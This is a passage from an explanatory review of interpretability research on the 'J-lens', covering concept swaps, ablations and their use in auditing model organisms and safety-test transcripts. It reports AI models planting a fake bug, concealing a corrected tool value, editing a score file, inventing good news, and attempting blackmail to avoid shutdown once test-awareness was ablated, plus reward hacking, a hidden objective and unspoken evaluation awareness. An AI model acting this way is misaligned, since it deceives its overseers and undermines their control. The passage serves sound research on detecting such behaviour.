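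Inserting 63 led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, which would be hard to explain if the swap had merely promoted words related to 63. The model apparently applied the remaining steps of the calculation to the inserted value. The swaps of 4 and 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition took place outside the J-space. The sketch is also incomplete, because most of the influence on the answer came through parts of the activations that the lens doesn't label.

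### One swap across many questions

If many operations can use a concept in the J-space, the same swap should work whatever the question is. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about France's capital, main language and continent. They replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space in the same way each time, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

The extended test covered four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items and four kinds of question. Swapping each item for each of the other three gave 12 swaps per question and 192 in all. In 76 of these, the answer appropriate to the new item became the model's top answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

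The 76 successes were spread very unevenly across the categories. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words in none of 48. Months and animals account for the other 34 successes, though swaps between animals rarely worked. After most failed swaps, the model still gave the correct answer for the original item, but the answer for the replacement often appeared lower in its ranking. The ordinary swap may have moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough, which would fit the larger number of successes at double strength.

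Success also depended on how strongly the original concept was active before the swap. Countries were the most active on average and number words the least. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside the J-space in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number words. Number swaps can work, since in other experiments they changed the stated line length and the result of the arithmetic problem. In the arithmetic problem, they worked well for numbers the model had calculated and poorly for most of the numbers in the prompt. The number words in the 48 failed trials also came from the prompt, but so did the countries in the successful trials.

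### The "Frenchness" hypothesis

Nanda considers a simpler explanation for many of these results. A model that completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" might never work out that the country is France and then look up its capital. It could infer from "champagne" that the topic has something to do with France, infer from "capital city" that the answer is a capital, and combine the two. If concepts are directions that add together, this might look like

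France ≈ "Frenchness" + "is a country"

Paris ≈ "Frenchness" + "is a capital"

Replacing "France" with "China" would then also replace "Frenchness" with a similar direction for China. Together with "is a capital", that direction would give Beijing. The swap would produce the expected answer even though the model had not reasoned from a country to its capital. An even simpler version assumes only that the vectors for France and Paris overlap, as those for "spider" and "8" might.

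Both versions of the hypothesis predict that swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. In Claude, however, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers, where it worked considerably better than swapping the answer. The model therefore seems to have relied on the country before it had worked out the capital. Nanda accepts this result as a reply to both versions.

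The reply has limits even for Claude. Gurnee and colleagues compared the timing on successful swaps in Sonnet 4.5, and the lead of about 17 percent is a median, so some of the questions could still work in the way Nanda describes. The timing result also covers the two-hop questions but not the set of 192 swaps, in which countries did far better than any other category. A shared direction such as "Frenchness" is most plausible for concepts like countries, capitals and languages.

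The results are less favourable in Qwen 3.6 27B, the open model that Nanda, Blank and Bhatia tested. They had to write new questions suited to its abilities. Swapping the intermediate in two-hop questions seemed to have a weak effect at first, but swapping the answer worked better throughout, although the two swaps were about equally effective in some individual prompts. These swaps therefore give no clear evidence that Qwen reasons in two steps. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with many pairs like France and Paris.

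The other tests had mixed results. The team replicated the experiments with typos and the multilingual experiments, which involved both reading and swapping the intermediate concept. Scores on word associations were poor, but Nanda counts this as a replication because the test accepted only one answer and the lens often showed related words. The team could not replicate the poetry and arithmetic experiments. Nanda suggests that Qwen's weaker abilities or mistakes by his team could explain this. The comparison was also inexact, because the team used new data and measured changes in probability, while the Anthropic paper counted changes in the model's first choice. But the rhyme and arithmetic results are among the strongest evidence that Claude uses intermediate concepts, and there is so far no sign of similar results in Qwen.

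The team also made a preliminary discovery of its own, involving Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary that each express a whole phrase. Tokens meaning "what does this mean" or "this sentence" appeared in the lens when the model read ambiguous text, and the model recognised puns and poems less often when the researchers steered against these tokens. For example, it normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but in one steered reply it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead.

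Nanda's best guess is that these tokens mark a procedure the model has started for working out what kind of text it is reading. If so, the lens can sometimes show an operation as well as the content the operation uses, as it also seems to do with "doubled" and "switch" in Claude. The evidence is still thin, because the team chose the prompts by hand, steering at a single position did not work, and removing the tokens' directions had little effect.

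### Removing the strongest concepts

A swap tests one concept at a time, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-space more generally by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token position across a band of layers. They spared directions for words that the unaltered model was likely to output next, to disrupt its reasoning without disrupting its ability to produce the answer. They used three strengths of ablation, which differed in the range of layers affected.

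As a check, they first ran the ablation on two-hop questions. Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of them correctly, but the strongest ablation reduced its accuracy to almost zero. The ablation changed the model's next-word predictions much less on ordinary text. The predictions that did change often depended on an overall understanding of the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The altered model still produced plausible but more generic words.

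The researchers then ran a set of fourteen tests:

| Result | Tests |
|---|---|
| Scores stay close to normal, even under the strongest ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) |
| Scores fall well below those of unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-hop questions, translating, writing sonnets |
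| Scores hold up much better when the model writes out its working | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), tested once with written reasoning and once with a direct answer |

The mathematics result fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results, since a model that writes them down relies less on holding them internally. Similarly, Okcu and colleagues found that transplanted reasoning could change an agent's choice of move where steering its activations could not.

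The design of the ablation may also contribute to the difference, because it left the directions for likely next words in place. An intermediate result such as 21 is the next word at some point when the model writes out its working, so its direction is kept there, but it is never the next word when the model answers directly, so its direction can be removed. Removing the same directions in both versions of the test would show how much this matters.

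The first two groups of tests differ in how the model has to answer, as well as in how much reasoning they require. In the tests where scores held up, the model mostly chooses from a few options or finds something in the text, while in most of the tests where it failed, it has to produce the answer itself. TriviaQA is the hardest test to fit into a division between automatic and flexible tasks. The researchers give one-step factual recall as an example of automatic processing, and many trivia questions appear to need only that. Yet TriviaQA scores collapsed, while scores on multiple-choice exam questions, many of which also test recall, did not.

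### Tasks that survive

If a swap does not affect how well the model does a task, the model may be doing the task without the J-space, or it may be using a workspace representation that the J-lens does not capture. The template lens, which can name concepts longer than one token, provides examples of the second case. In one test, the model had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the J-lens vectors of the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the answer, but swapping the template vectors of the full names changed it from "Russian" to "German". With the J-lens alone, one might have concluded that the answer did not depend on the composer's name.

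In a larger test of 112 concept pairs, J-lens swaps became much less successful when the concept's name was longer than one token, while template swaps did not. The count that governs line breaks could be a similar case. Its absence from the lens shows that the model does not represent it in the directions for number words, but the model might represent it in another direction that is just as available for reasoning. To settle this, researchers would have to find the state that sets the line breaks, change it, and see whether the model's statements about line length change too.

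The result can also depend on which layers researchers intervene in. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as France in a sentence about a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" in the early workspace layers barely affected the first task, but it made the model about five times as likely to fail the second by saying "France". Removing another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. Removing "France" in the late workspace layers made the model less likely to say it in both tasks.

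The model therefore seems to need an early representation of France to avoid the word, but not to say it. Naming the country is an explicit report, which the workspace account places among the tasks that need the J-space. If the experiment had tested only the early layers, naming the country would have looked automatic.

A test score can also miss a change in the output. When the researchers removed J-space content while the model wrote short stories, the quality of the stories fell only slightly, but the stories described their characters' experiences less often. Someone who measured only quality would have concluded that storytelling mostly survives the removal and missed the decline in an important part of it.

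Because it is often unclear which tasks should count as automatic, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an automatic task, for a language model, could be defined as one that does not need the J-space. They note that this would match human automaticity only in part. The definition is workable, but it makes the claim that automatic tasks survive without the J-space true by definition. To test that claim, researchers need another way to identify automatic tasks.

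Interference from a second task could test the distinction between automatic and flexible tasks without relying on the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 had to hold another concept in mind while doing a sum, the answer to the sum was among the top five lens words in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it did the sum alone. An experiment could have the model do a sum while it breaks lines or states their length, and measure only its accuracy. If the stated lengths became less accurate and the line breaks did not, that would support the distinction.

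The researchers propose that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the context calls for, and bypasses it when the operation is routine. They acknowledge that they cannot yet tell in advance whether an unfamiliar task will use the J-space. They chose the language and line-width tasks because the distinction seemed clear there, so those experiments illustrate the proposal better than they test it. A stronger test would be to predict which tasks in a new set use the J-space before running any swaps or ablations, and to include cases like TriviaQA where the classification is uncertain.

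## From an active concept to a goal or motive

A swap that changes an answer shows that the model used a concept in one step. To explain why a model lied or broke a rule, an investigator also needs to know what goal that step served. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda separates techniques that find a model's variables from techniques that find its algorithms. A variable is a piece of stored information, such as "spider". An algorithm is the series of operations that produces and acts on variables. Nanda says the J-lens finds variables, but he doesn't expect it to reveal much about how a model computes them, beyond what researchers can infer by reading and changing the variables.

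A claim about motive is partly a claim about the algorithm. If the coding agent deleted the log files to hide a mistake, then the mistake must have led to the deletion, and the agent would have kept the files if deleting them had hidden nothing. A readout that contains "logs", "mistake" and "hide" establishes neither, because the agent could have considered hiding the mistake but deleted the logs to free up disk space.

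### The word "fake" in three audits

Anthropic tests its models before release by putting them in situations that might provoke bad behaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to six transcripts from such tests. "Fake" was prominent in several of them, but it seems to have concerned something different each time:

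| Model and situation | Where "fake" appeared | What it seems to concern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 reads search results that an auditor has invented | Inside the search results | The material the model is reading |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fails to find a bug and decides to plant one | At the word "add", as it decides | The model's own next action |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails about an executive's affair and its own shutdown | Early in the prompt | The whole situation |

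In the Opus 4.5 case, an auditing agent told the model to search for anything it was curious about, and it looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 left these claims out of its answer and instead described made-up progress in interpretability. Inside the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison".

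The readout suggests that Opus 4.5 ignored the results because it took them for a prompt injection. Nanda had not thought of this explanation when he first read the case, and he is impressed that the lens could supply it. But a suspected prompt injection doesn't explain why the model invented good news instead of saying that the results looked suspicious. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the readout changed to words such as "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure".

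Opus 4.6 was looking for a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system. After failing to find one, it decided to add a bug itself and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at "add", before the model had written any word connected with deception. "Fake" then stayed in the readout the whole time the model wavered between planting the bug and making another honest attempt. The word therefore shows that the model was considering planting a bug, but not which option it would choose.

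The model may represent the same concept in all three cases, something like "this is not genuine". If so, the readings are correct, and the cases differ in what the concept is about and what the model does with it, neither of which the lens shows. In the first two cases, the researchers used the surrounding transcript to tell whether a model had spotted a deception or was about to commit one. They tested the third with an intervention.

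The other Opus 4.6 transcripts are similarly ambiguous. In one, a tool returned a wrong value, and the model replaced it with the correct one without telling anyone. "Hiding" appeared in the readout as the model called the tool, before the wrong value came back. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, which described tool calls as private. "Secret" appeared after the wrong value arrived. The model did conceal the correction, but neither word shows whether it was covering up a fault or considered the correction a detail the user didn't need.

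In another transcript, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. "Manipulation" appeared as the model typed the false figures. "Realistic" appeared in the sentence where it decided to make the edit, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the model intended the figures to look plausible. Of the words in these transcripts, "realistic" comes closest to expressing a purpose, because it describes what the edit was supposed to achieve. However, this interpretation rests on one readout from one transcript.

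The word "fictional" is no easier to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues count it among the words that show a model suspects it is being tested, but it also appeared at the start of Sonnet 4.5's turn when they asked the model to play characters such as a demon or a poet. A monitor that treated "fictional" as a sign of suspicion would flag ordinary role-play. Nanda expects a monitor for hidden deception to produce many such false positives, and does not consider the Opus 4.6 transcripts strong evidence that the lens would be useful in practice.

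### The blackmail scenario

The Sonnet 4.5 transcript comes from a scenario that Anthropic had used before. The model is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut it down that day. Gurnee and colleagues read all the words below from the model's activations as it processed the prompt, before it produced any output.

| Point in the prompt | Words in the readout |
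|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "black", "compromise", "scandal" |
| End of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" |
| Announcement of the shutdown | "threat", "survival", "shutdown", "self", "preservation" |
| Timestamp showing that the shutdown is near | "destruction", "death", "shutdown" |
| Just before the model's turn | "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder", "solution" |

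Gurnee and colleagues interpret this sequence as the model recognising an opportunity for blackmail, treating its shutdown as a threat to its existence, and considering coercion as a response. The words also fit a simpler explanation, that the model is following a plot. A reader of a thriller with these events would think of leverage and murder without planning either. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs across six versions of the scenario, so if "leverage" did reflect a plan, the model consistently rejected it.

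"Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the prompt, and the researchers tested whether this apparent recognition of a test contributed to the model's good behaviour. They chose 28 words and word fragments that clearly suggested an artificial situation, such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". They removed their J-lens directions at every token position in the workspace layers and ran each of the six prompts 30 times.

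| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

If the ablation had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered group would be about 1 in 10,000. The change in behaviour is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the model still refused in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds such as "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour but not the only one.

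### Recognising a test and saying so

Nanda objects that the ablation may have just stopped the model from writing certain words. Removing the J-lens direction for "scenario" should make the model less likely to write "scenario". In these runs the model writes out its reasoning before acting, and a model that writes "this is clearly a test" will probably behave differently from one that doesn't, even if both recognised the test. Nanda suspects that deleting the 28 words from the model's output vocabulary, without touching its activations, would also have greatly reduced how often it said it was being tested.

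He still expects the ablation to have had some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 of 180 ordinary runs (about 29%) where it did not mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the altered model's rate of 7%, about four of those runs should have included an attempt, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. But those runs were not a random sample. In many of them, the model may have refused on ethical grounds right away and had no reason to discuss whether the scenario was real.

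In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suppressed the awareness of being tested in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They identified the neurons (single units inside the MLPs) whose activity changed most when the model wrote that it was being tested. They then fixed those neurons at their average level from the other parts of the reasoning, while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its reasoning and answer. The model refused harmful requests less often, even in runs where it had not mentioned a test, and the written statements accounted for only 4–10% of the decrease in refusals.

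That result counts against the idea that writing the words accounts for most of the effect, at least in QwQ-32B. But Feng and colleagues also found that the same neurons contribute directly to the direction that makes the model refuse, and that this contribution accounted for about half of the decrease. Altering the neurons therefore weakened refusal directly, as well as affecting the model's awareness of the test. The blackmail ablation could have a similar confound if directions such as "fake" and "sham" carry some disapproval of dishonesty. Removing the directions for 28 unrelated words, or for words of disapproval unrelated to tests, would help show whether it does.

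The link between internal recognition and what a model says also varies between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering activations towards a direction for evaluation made several open models say more often that they were being tested. The largest effect in Olmo3-7B Think was more than three times that in Olmo3-32B Think.

If the J-lens could detect when a model recognises something without saying so, auditors could rely less on what the model says. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why this would be useful, citing results from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in 2.3% of cases,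 compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Its lower rate of unprompted mentions therefore does not mean that it was worse at recognising tests.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, a model trained to have a known property, to check whether interpretability tools can detect when a model recognises an evaluation without saying so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and to leave both the symbol and the suspicion out of its written reasoning. The symbol therefore marks which prompts the model took for evaluations. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations with ten probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None predicted it reliably.

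This tested a rather narrow kind of recognition. The model produced the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It seems to have learned to mark exam questions more than staged situations like the blackmail scenario. The researchers also built every tool on the original Qwen model so that the tools wouldn't learn what the symbol meant, but training may have changed how the model represents evaluations. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on the lens alone. Nanda says that if "fake" appeared during a test and the model's output didn't mention it, he would moderately increase his estimate that the model had recognised the test.

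### Models with a known flaw

Nobody can check a suspected motive in an ordinary model against the truth. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also applied the J-lens to two model organisms that researchers at Anthropic had previously trained to misbehave. The developers know what behaviour the training produced, so it is possible to check whether the readout reveals it.

The first model learned to reward hack, which means to get a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Its training had several stages, and Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions:

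1. a baseline that had seen no material about reward hacking;
2. a version trained on invented documents describing particular hacks;
3. a version that had then practised on coding tasks, where it learned to hack and became misaligned more broadly;
4. a version that had also undergone safety training, which improved its behaviour in chat but left some of the misalignment in coding tasks.

The researchers used 40 ordinary coding requests. Half asked for a function for the user's own system and did not mention tests, and half included a test the code had to pass. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the top ten in the workspace layers at the start of the model's reply. The signal was strongest when they began the reply with "I" and read the activation at that word. In one example, a user wanted a function to check credit card numbers.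 The baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" dominated the readouts of the other three versions.

Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a representation of deceptive intent. But the words were already common in the second version, which had been trained on documents about hacking but had not yet practised it. They also appeared when the request included no test that the model could cheat on. This suggests that the invented documents made deception a permanent topic whenever the model wrote code. However, practice in hacking strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, so the signal also changed with the behaviour. It was absent on requests unrelated to coding, which fits both explanations because the documents and the misbehaviour both concerned code.

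The second model had a hidden objective. Its developers trained it to believe that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, have a fixed set of biases. For example, they supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. In the original study, several teams tried to discover the objective with auditing techniques.

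Gurnee and colleagues looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of the model's reply. Both appeared on requests that gave the model a chance to act on its objective, such as one for a banana bread recipe. They also appeared when a user said "Tell me about yourself" or asked for 17 times 23. The counts were slightly higher for requests like the recipe than for the other two kinds of prompt. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the objective, and neither appeared in the trained model under the logit lens.

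An auditor who saw these two words would have a valuable clue, since nothing in the arithmetic question suggests rewards or biases. Nanda is very impressed by the result, given how much effort human researchers had needed to find the objective. He is less impressed by the reward-hacking result, because he suspects that broad misalignment has a strong and easily found direction of its own. He also doubts how well the hidden-objective result would apply to real models, since narrow training tends to disturb a model's internals, for instance by making the subject of the training active all the time. Other research supports this concern. It found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes activations even on the first few tokens of random text, and that those changes can reveal the subject.

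The arithmetic prompt shows this problem most clearly. The answer to 17 times 23 is 391, and adding chocolate or bottled water to it would not serve the objective. A goal could still be active when the model has no way to act on it, just as a person on a diet might think about food during a meeting. But a model might also produce the same readout if it had only read about biased reward models and never learned to please them, or if its developers had trained it to resist those biases.

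Two experiments could distinguish a goal from a topic. The first would train another model on the documents about biased reward models without rewarding it for exploiting the biases. If "reward" and "bias" also appeared in that model, their presence in the original would not be evidence of its objective. The second would remove the directions for those two words from the original model and ask it for a banana bread recipe. If the recipe no longer included chocolate but was otherwise sound, the representation would at least be a proximal driver of the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to screen for such flaws, which requires only that the words attract an auditor's attention.

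### The next move and the rest of the plan

A goal usually involves more than one action, so a researcher might look for it in a model's plan. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to decode plans from gpt-oss-20b, whose moves Okcu and colleagues had been unable to steer. They used a similar task, in which the agent saw a complete grid as text and chose one move at a time to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible.

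Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to predict up to ten moves from three activations, taken either just before the model began reasoning or just after it had finished. The network had to predict all the moves at once, so that it could not use each move to guess the next and produce a plausible route that the activations did not contain. A prediction counted as correct only if every move up to that point was right.

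| Number of opening moves predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | Lower | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | Lower | 0.006% |

The next move was much easier to decode from activations after the reasoning than from those before it, in line with the probes that predicted decisions about tool calls. The later activations were more informative for the first four moves, but the earlier ones were slightly more informative from the fifth move on. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations away from the wider route and towards the immediate action.

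The results for longer plans are weak evidence of a stored plan. They are far better than random guessing, but random guessing is easy to beat in a grid, where an agent often makes several moves in the same direction. The agent also reasoned afresh before every move, so its fifth move came from a later decision. The network may have predicted that move without a stored plan, from information about the grid's layout that the agent would use again later. The researchers think it unlikely that their network was working out the route itself, because larger networks did not consistently do better.

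The goal's location also became harder to read as the model reasoned. Arghal and colleagues used another probe to reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the positions of the agent and the goal. The map was about 75% accurate before reasoning and 60% after. An auditor who looked only at the moment of action, when the next move is clearest, would therefore find less information about where the agent was heading.

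The map also helps distinguish an agent that acts oddly because it has a different goal from one that is wrong about its situation. Arghal and colleagues took the moves that were mistakes on the true grid and checked them against the decoded map. On average, 57.9% would have been correct if the map had been accurate. A false belief is a reasonable explanation for those moves, without supposing a different goal. However, the true grid predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, which suggests that the map missed some of the information the model had.

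Arghal and colleagues, like Okcu and colleagues, found that editing activations gave little control over the moves. They took activations from a run in which the agent or goal was in a different place and inserted them into the original run. Replacing the activations in a single layer changed none of the 456 moves they tested. Replacing them in all layers at once did change the moves, both at the tokens that describe the grid and at the token just before the answer. But replacing every layer at the grid tokens is much like giving the model a different grid to read, so it gives little evidence of where the model keeps its goal.

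### Readouts that come closer to a purpose

Some concepts seem to describe what a model is doing with its information. The best candidates so far are the Chinese tokens in Qwen that mean roughly "what does this mean" and "this sentence". Nanda's team first noticed them at the line break after lines of verse such as "the drummer boy marched in line". Before the line break, the text could be ordinary prose, but the break suggests a song or a poem. Shortly after the tokens appeared, "song" or "poem" appeared in the readout. When the team added text that made the genre clear, the tokens became much less common and the genre appeared sooner.

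The tokens also appeared on crossword clues, tweets and wordplay, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. They were concentrated on punctuation and line breaks, where other research suggests that models summarise the preceding text. This pattern fits Nanda's guess that the tokens mark a procedure for interpreting unclear text. But they also appeared on a string of random characters, which has no genre to identify. Nanda accepts that the tokens might only indicate confusion, or might be a by-product of the interpretation that plays no part in starting it.

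The team tested steering on two prompts each for puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay, with 50 replies per prompt. For each prompt, they used the strongest steering that left the model coherent and counted only coherent replies that stayed on the subject. Recognition fell more than under the comparison steering. These precautions make general damage a less likely explanation for the drop, though Nanda does not think they rule it out.

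If his guess is right, these tokens are variables that name an algorithm, but we could identify the algorithm without knowing the model's motive for using it. A model might interpret an ambiguous sentence to help its writer or to find a loophole in an instruction, and the same tokens could appear in both cases.

Gurnee and colleagues instead studied purpose by training a model to have certain concepts active and then looking at how its behaviour changed, a method they call counterfactual reflection training. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, teaching it what to say when asked about its principles should affect how it behaves when nobody asks.

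They collected 10,000 tasks, had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and cut it off at a random point. Then they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and had the model write a reflection of two to four paragraphs using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They removed the principles from the text and trained the model to produce only the reflection. In one example, the model had silenced a failing test by making a function always return "False", and in its reflection it called this deceptive. The training never included an example of the model handling the task honestly.

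Gurnee and colleagues then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one, and the model had to write a short progress report. In 100 shorter scenarios, the instructions gave the model a professional role with a hidden deceptive purpose, such as exaggerating legal risks to win more work. Another model scored the answers from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (fully deceptive).

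After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly", "truth" and "constitution" became more active in the lens while the model read these prompts. The researchers removed the directions for such words from both the original and the trained model, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Average dishonesty score | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
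|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on a fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Roles with a hidden purpose | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the bug reports, removing the words undid about five sixths of the improvement and had no effect on the original model, so the removal probably did not just make models less honest in general. On the role-play scenarios, it also made the original model more deceptive, so part of the trained model's decline may be unrelated to the new training. With the words removed from both models, the trained one still scored far better, at 0.23 compared with 0.48 for the original. Much of what it learned for those scenarios must therefore depend on something other than these words.

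In the bug reports, the concepts that training introduced drive the honest behaviour, and their content matches the reason the researchers wanted the model to have. That comes closer to showing a purpose than finding "reward" in the answer to an arithmetic question does. But "honest" and "truth" may mainly encourage a confessional style of writing, much as removing "scenario" may have changed what the model wrote in the blackmail runs. The evidence for a general purpose would be stronger if the same concepts also drove honest actions that involve no statement, such as leaving a failing test in place. Nanda likes the experiment but does not count it as much evidence for the J-space account in particular, because he thinks several theories of how language models work could have inspired it.

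### Testing a suspected motive

Nanda divides model forensics into generating hypotheses about why a model did something and validating them. He considers the J-lens clearly useful for the first task and less useful for the second. He would run it early in an investigation, treat a suspicious word as some evidence, and compare it with the results of other techniques, including the natural language autoencoders that auditors already use. In the case of the invented search results, he thinks a language model given the top ten lens words at every position would probably have flagged the references to prompt injection.

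A readout that shows nothing suspicious is also weak evidence that a model has no bad motive. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. If training reinforces a harmful behaviour often enough, the behaviour might run automatically, as line breaking does. A plan might also depend on a concept that no single token names.

An investigator can confirm a motive by changing the situation so that different motives lead to different actions. Arghal and colleagues did this in a small experiment with keys. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, their agent always collected the key it needed. They then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its moves off the best route, 75% led towards the key. The need to open a door cannot explain those detours. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned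 to associate keys with progress in games. An activation for "key" would probably have been similar with and without the door.

An investigator could apply the same approach to the bug that Opus 4.6 planted. The model might have planted it to avoid admitting failure, to satisfy whatever would judge its work, or because it misread the task as a request for a demonstration. "Panic" and "fake" are compatible with all three explanations. The investigator could rerun the task while telling the model that finding no bug is acceptable, removing every sign that someone will score the work, or stating that planted bugs do not count. If only the assurance about finding no bug stopped the fabrication, that would be evidence that the model planted the bug to avoid admitting failure. The investigator could then rerun the original task with the direction for "panic" removed, and check whether the model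 honestly reported finding nothing.

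## Descriptions of activations in words

When "panic" and "fake" appear in a J-lens readout, the reader has to guess how they are related. A sentence such as "the model is about to invent a bug because it could not find one" would state the relation. Activation verbalizers, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, produce such sentences. But any competent language model can write a plausible explanation of why a model did something, even without access to that model's activations.

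### Training a natural language autoencoder

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models trained together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns those paragraphs back into an activation. If the result is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

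Both models start as copies of the target, the model whose activations the researchers want to read. The verbalizer receives a fixed instruction to describe a vector, with a single activation inserted where one of the words would be. It does not receive the target's prompt, the target's output or any other activation. The reconstructor receives only the verbalizer's text. It has the target's layers up to layer l, where the activation came from, and a learned map converts its own activation at the last token into a guess. Training reduces the average squared distance between the guess and the original:

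L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Training did not work from scratch, because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage, they rewarded the verbalizer more for descriptions that the reconstructor could convert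 back more accurately, and continued training the reconstructor. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

In the first stage, the verbalizer learns to write from Claude's guesses about what a model might be "thinking about", and its later descriptions keep the style of those guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces biases they have not studied carefully.

### Asking an oracle a question

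An activation oracle answers a specific question about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained one on about a million examples whose answers came from the text that produced the activations. Some questions were about the instructions a model had been given, others were yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review was positive, and the rest were about which words came just before or after the activations.

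| Model | What it receives | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| NLA verbalizer | One activation and a fixed instruction | Text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation |
| NLA reconstructor | The verbalizer's text | The original activation |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations, their layer number and a question | The correct answer, known from the source text |

None of the three receives the target's prompt as text. The oracle is easier to direct than an NLA, but the question also gives it a cue. If an investigator asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can answer "yes" because the question makes that answer likely. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple changes in wording moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracle often guesses wrongly and was not trained to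 express uncertainty.

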